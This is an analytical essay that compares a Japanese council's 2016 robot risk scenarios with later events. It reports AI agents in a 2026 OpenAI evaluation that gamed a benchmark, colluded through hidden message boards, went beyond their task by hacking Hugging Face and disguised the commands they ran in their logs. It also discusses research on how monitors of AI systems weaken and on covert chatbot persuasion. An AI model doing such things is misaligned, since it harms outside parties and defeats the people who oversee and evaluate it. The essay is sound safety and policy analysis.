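More than ten years after the council published its robot scenarios, AIs often work with other AIs, so at least the second of its four stages has begun. Some of the scenarios can now be compared with later events.

### A rule for hits and misses

People who already know what happened can easily read it into a vague entry, so they need to fix the rule before they compare. Each entry has a cause, a kind of machine and a harm, which gives three possible results:

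- An entry is a hit if a documented event outside an experiment has the same cause, the same kind of machine and the same harm.
- It is a partial hit if the cause is at least similar but the machine or the harm differs, or if only experiments show the harm.
- It is a miss if no known event or experiment has a similar cause.

The rule suits entries from the first two stages only, since it is too early to call a stage 4 entry a miss. It doesn't test the ratings, because a single event cannot show whether "low" was the right likelihood. For six of the entries, it gives these results:

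| Entry | Cause | Machine | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules link up in an unplanned way | Similar | Software agents | Similar | Partial hit |
| Several AIs control one robot in an opaque way | Similar | Software agents | Similar | Partial hit |
| Somebody manipulates a user's decisions through a robot | Same | Chatbots | In experiments only | Partial hit |
| A driver with hands off the wheel cannot respond | Same | A less automated car | Same | Partial hit |
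| A company fails and its robot dog stops singing | Same | Companion robot | Distress, but no known illness | Partial hit |
| A friendly robot collects money for fraudsters | No known case | – | – | Miss |

### Unplanned links and the July 2026 attack

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a round of tests with ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a way to communicate, set up a message board and used it to help each other cheat.

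METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what followed. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent organised much of the cheating and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

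Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the case was likely to raise questions about liability and about what companies have to disclose.

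The council's entry fits this event quite well if software agents replace the robot. Systems linked up in a way nobody had planned and then behaved unexpectedly. The council had also listed security and loss of control as secondary risks, and both problems followed. But the council seems to have imagined modules that happen to be compatible, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways to communicate. They also had a common reason to cheat, which the entry does not mention.

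The difference affects which tests are needed. Nobody would have run the council's proposed integration tests on these agents, because OpenAI did not want them to work together at all. OpenAI needed to test whether the agents could reach each other.

The council rated this scenario as unlikely but very damaging. One attack in ten years does not prove the likelihood rating wrong, but there were earlier signs of the same behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, noted in a summary with the same title that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A council rating the scenario today would have good reason to choose a likelihood higher than "low".

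### Can anyone tell why linked AIs act?

The July attack is also a useful test of the scenario in which several AIs jointly and opaquely control one robot, because the investigators had unusually good records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning.

The investigators still couldn't read most of the transcripts, since a single one could be millions of words long. They gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

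This is only a partial match because the agents' reasons for joining the attack were not really hidden, and the investigators did establish them. The investigators' problem was that they had too much material to check, rather than none, though an official waiting for an explanation might not notice the difference.

The council's main remedy for opacity was to keep logs. This was good advice, because the investigation would have been impossible without them. However, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this trick. They saw no agent successfully change its past records, but could not rule it out. Anyone who relies on logs therefore also has to consider whether the AI can tamper with them.

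The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also provides evidence of a wider trend. A system is "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor, often another AI that reads the system's actions, its reasoning or both, can catch it doing something undesirable. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The institute had warned of this in May. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in tests of unreleased models that some properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

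These results make the council's scenario more worrying but do not confirm its cause. The council thought AIs would become opaque because they worked together in complicated ways, but an AI that is hard to monitor on its own would be a problem even without a network.

### Manipulated decisions

The council thought it moderately likely that somebody would manipulate a user's decisions through a robot, and expected this to cause large damage. Researchers have since measured how far chatbots can change people's minds, and their results seem at first to conflict.

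Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a conversation about something else did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

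Slowing the AI to human speed and limiting its messages to human length closed the gap, probably because the AI could no longer make as many claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

AI also increased donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

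In these experiments, somebody argued openly for a position. The council was more worried about people who do not notice that an AI is steering them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that case directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot in everyday life. For one group, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.

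After eight weeks, support for a basic income had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be chance. A broader set of questions did show a small shift, however. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. People who probably heard more of the arguments were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

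The studies are compatible. AI can be very persuasive in a long conversation about one subject, but its passing remarks have little effect. The council was therefore right that AI could influence decisions, but there is not much evidence yet that hidden manipulation causes large damage.

That could change. Velez and colleagues only gave the chatbot instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also pointed out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. A household robot that talked to its owner every day for years might have more chances to persuade them than a chatbot had in eight weeks.

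The council proposed setting indicators when designing a system and watching how AI affects people's decisions, but did not explain what to measure. The researchers made the more practical suggestion that independent auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political.

### Cars, companion robots and fraud

In March 2018, a Tesla with Autopilot on steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had not reacted, probably because of a phone game, and had relied too much on Autopilot. The crash resembles the council's scenario about a driver with hands off the wheel, but the council wrote about level 3 cars. Autopilot was a level 2 system, which requires constant supervision.

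The driver in this crash seems to have been inattentive rather than unskilled, so a system that checks where the driver is looking would probably have helped more than the driving courses the council recommended. One crash cannot show which problem is more common, so a transport ministry would need accident records that distinguish inattention from lack of skill.

The singing robot dog scenario comes closest to fully matching a later event. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after it failed to raise money. Its talking companion robot for children, Moxie, depended on the company's online service, so parents had to tell their children that the robot would stop talking. The cause matches the council's scenario, but the owners were families with children rather than elderly people, and there is no known case of anyone's health declining.

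Embodied released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from their own computers. This was a more practical remedy than the data portability the council had suggested for the dog. A revised entry could ask manufacturers to prepare such software before they run out of money.

No known case seems to match the scenario in which a friendly humanoid robot collects cash for fraudsters, although the council considered it as likely as the bankruptcy in the silent dog scenario. Fraudsters mostly use AI to imitate people. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues.

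The council expected a machine to replace the accomplice, but AI turned out to be more useful for deceiving the victim. Registering robots, as the council suggested, would not have protected Arup. In this case, starting with robots led the council to focus on the wrong part of the problem.

### What the catalogue lacks

No entry describes an AI that, without being told to, breaks into another system because this helps with its task. The attackers in the council's hacking scenarios all seem to be people. The July attack was not the only event of this kind in 2026. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of the institute's own tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. This was one of several such incidents in the sector.

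The catalogue also has no entry for:

- harm during development and testing, since every scenario is about a system in use
- AIs that recruit other AIs and give them work
- AIs that falsify the records of what they did
- convincing copies of real people's faces and voices

The ten categories could have covered all of these events. The July attack would fit under the communications network, because many AIs produced an event that nobody intended, and also under security and loss of control. The choice of heading would matter, because an official who saw the attack only as a security problem might concentrate on how Hugging Face could defend itself and overlook how OpenAI should restrain its agents.

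So the council had suitable headings but did not think of the case. Its two scenarios about loss of control involve a hijacked robot and a malfunctioning car, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and were neither hijacked nor broken in the usual sense. The council came close to this idea in its principles for developers, where it asked them to consider the goals and rewards an AI works towards. One scenario about a robot that pursues a reasonable goal by unacceptable means would have filled the most important gap. A second could have covered other robots copying the first, since later experiments showed that cheating can spread between agents.

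### The problem of hindsight

A list of twenty loosely worded entries will nearly always match something, so five partial hits out of six may be less impressive than they look. Suppose each entry has a 20 per cent chance of resembling some event over ten years by luck, and that the entries are independent. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, and the expected number of matches is four.

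The choice of entries also makes the council's scenarios look more accurate than they were, because people naturally pick entries they have evidence for, and there is more evidence about things that happened. A fairer check would cover all the entries from the first two stages, including the one in which terrorists enter Japan by remote-controlled robot.

One event can also count towards several scenarios. The July attack could support the scenarios about a hacked cloud service, unplanned links and opacity, and a reader who counted it for all three would record three successes from one week in July.

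Some entries were hardly forecasts, because similar events had already happened. In 2015, two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on an American motorway. The council's scenario about hijacked robot software was a sensible warning in 2016, but the council deserves little credit for predicting it.

The council rated the likelihood of six scenarios as "low", and something similar to one of them has since happened. That is no reason to think the ratings were careless. If "low" meant a 10 per cent chance over ten years, and the six scenarios were independent, the chance that at least one would occur was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent.

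In a better test, judges would try to match later events with a mix of the council's entries and twenty fears about technology from magazines of the same year, with the names removed. If the magazine fears matched later events equally well, the council's method would have added little foresight, though its entries might still have been more useful for planning.

### Whether the revision took place

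ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 called for constant revision, which has happened only in part. The successor council's sector scenarios had a different format and covered different services, and the twenty robot scenarios seem to have kept their ratings from June 2016.

The 2016 council changed its forecast for loss of control after only two months, which showed that revision was worthwhile. Yet it set out no procedure for reviewing the scenarios, although it wrote in the chapter on measuring prosperity and happiness that indicators need timely review, with a procedure prepared in advance. It also wanted the data underlying the indicators to be public so that anyone could check them.

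### What a review would need

A review depends on incident reports, which must include near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If other developers had known about these signs, they could have checked their own tests before July. The 2016 council listed sharing incident information as a future task, but only as part of its work on security.

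The reports also have to cover the right questions. As The Decoder reported, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or colluded. The investigators should then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned changes would remove it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner.

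OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation of the July attack would not cover how well the safeguards had worked or whether the planned changes would help. A council could therefore use the findings to rewrite its scenario, but not to choose a response.

The investigators also needed OpenAI's invitation. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their decisions about the text. A government that could demand reports would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies. Japan's government can investigate when AI harms people's rights, but this power may not cover a near miss that harms nobody.

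AISI set a good example when it followed up its own incident. It paused its riskiest tests and promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and a review of how it designs tests. In October it reported publicly on these changes and on what remained to be done.

Ratings need dates and a set period after which somebody checks them. Without such a period, nobody can show that the Japanese ratings were wrong. Checks can be useful within months. In its work on monitoring, the institute published its expectations in May, tracked the relevant properties in new models, and knew by December that some of its expectations had been too optimistic.

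A revised entry on unplanned links might look like this. The right-hand column is an invented example, not a proposal by either council:

| Field | June 2016 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Robot modules link up in an unplanned way, and the robot behaves unexpectedly | AI agents that should work separately communicate and attack an outside system |
| Likelihood | Low | High, meaning more than a 10 per cent chance in Japan within five years |
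| Damage | Large | Large |
| Evidence | None given | The July 2026 attack and earlier unauthorised message boards |
| Response | Find the cause and repeat integration tests | Test whether separate agents can reach each other, and protect the logs from them |
| Who acts | Not stated | Developers, with one named ministry checking |
| Next review | Not stated | December 2027, or after the next incident |

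A review has to be able to retire entries, or the list will grow too long for people to read. A council could merge the two nearly identical scenarios about drivers, and pass the scenario about a robot that freezes on a slow network to the regulators who already deal with product safety. It could also replace the scenario about a robot that collects money for fraudsters with one about copied faces and voices.

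The council should keep retired entries public, with the date and reason for their retirement. If it deleted the fraud robot entry, later readers would find five partial hits among the five remaining entries and never learn about the miss.
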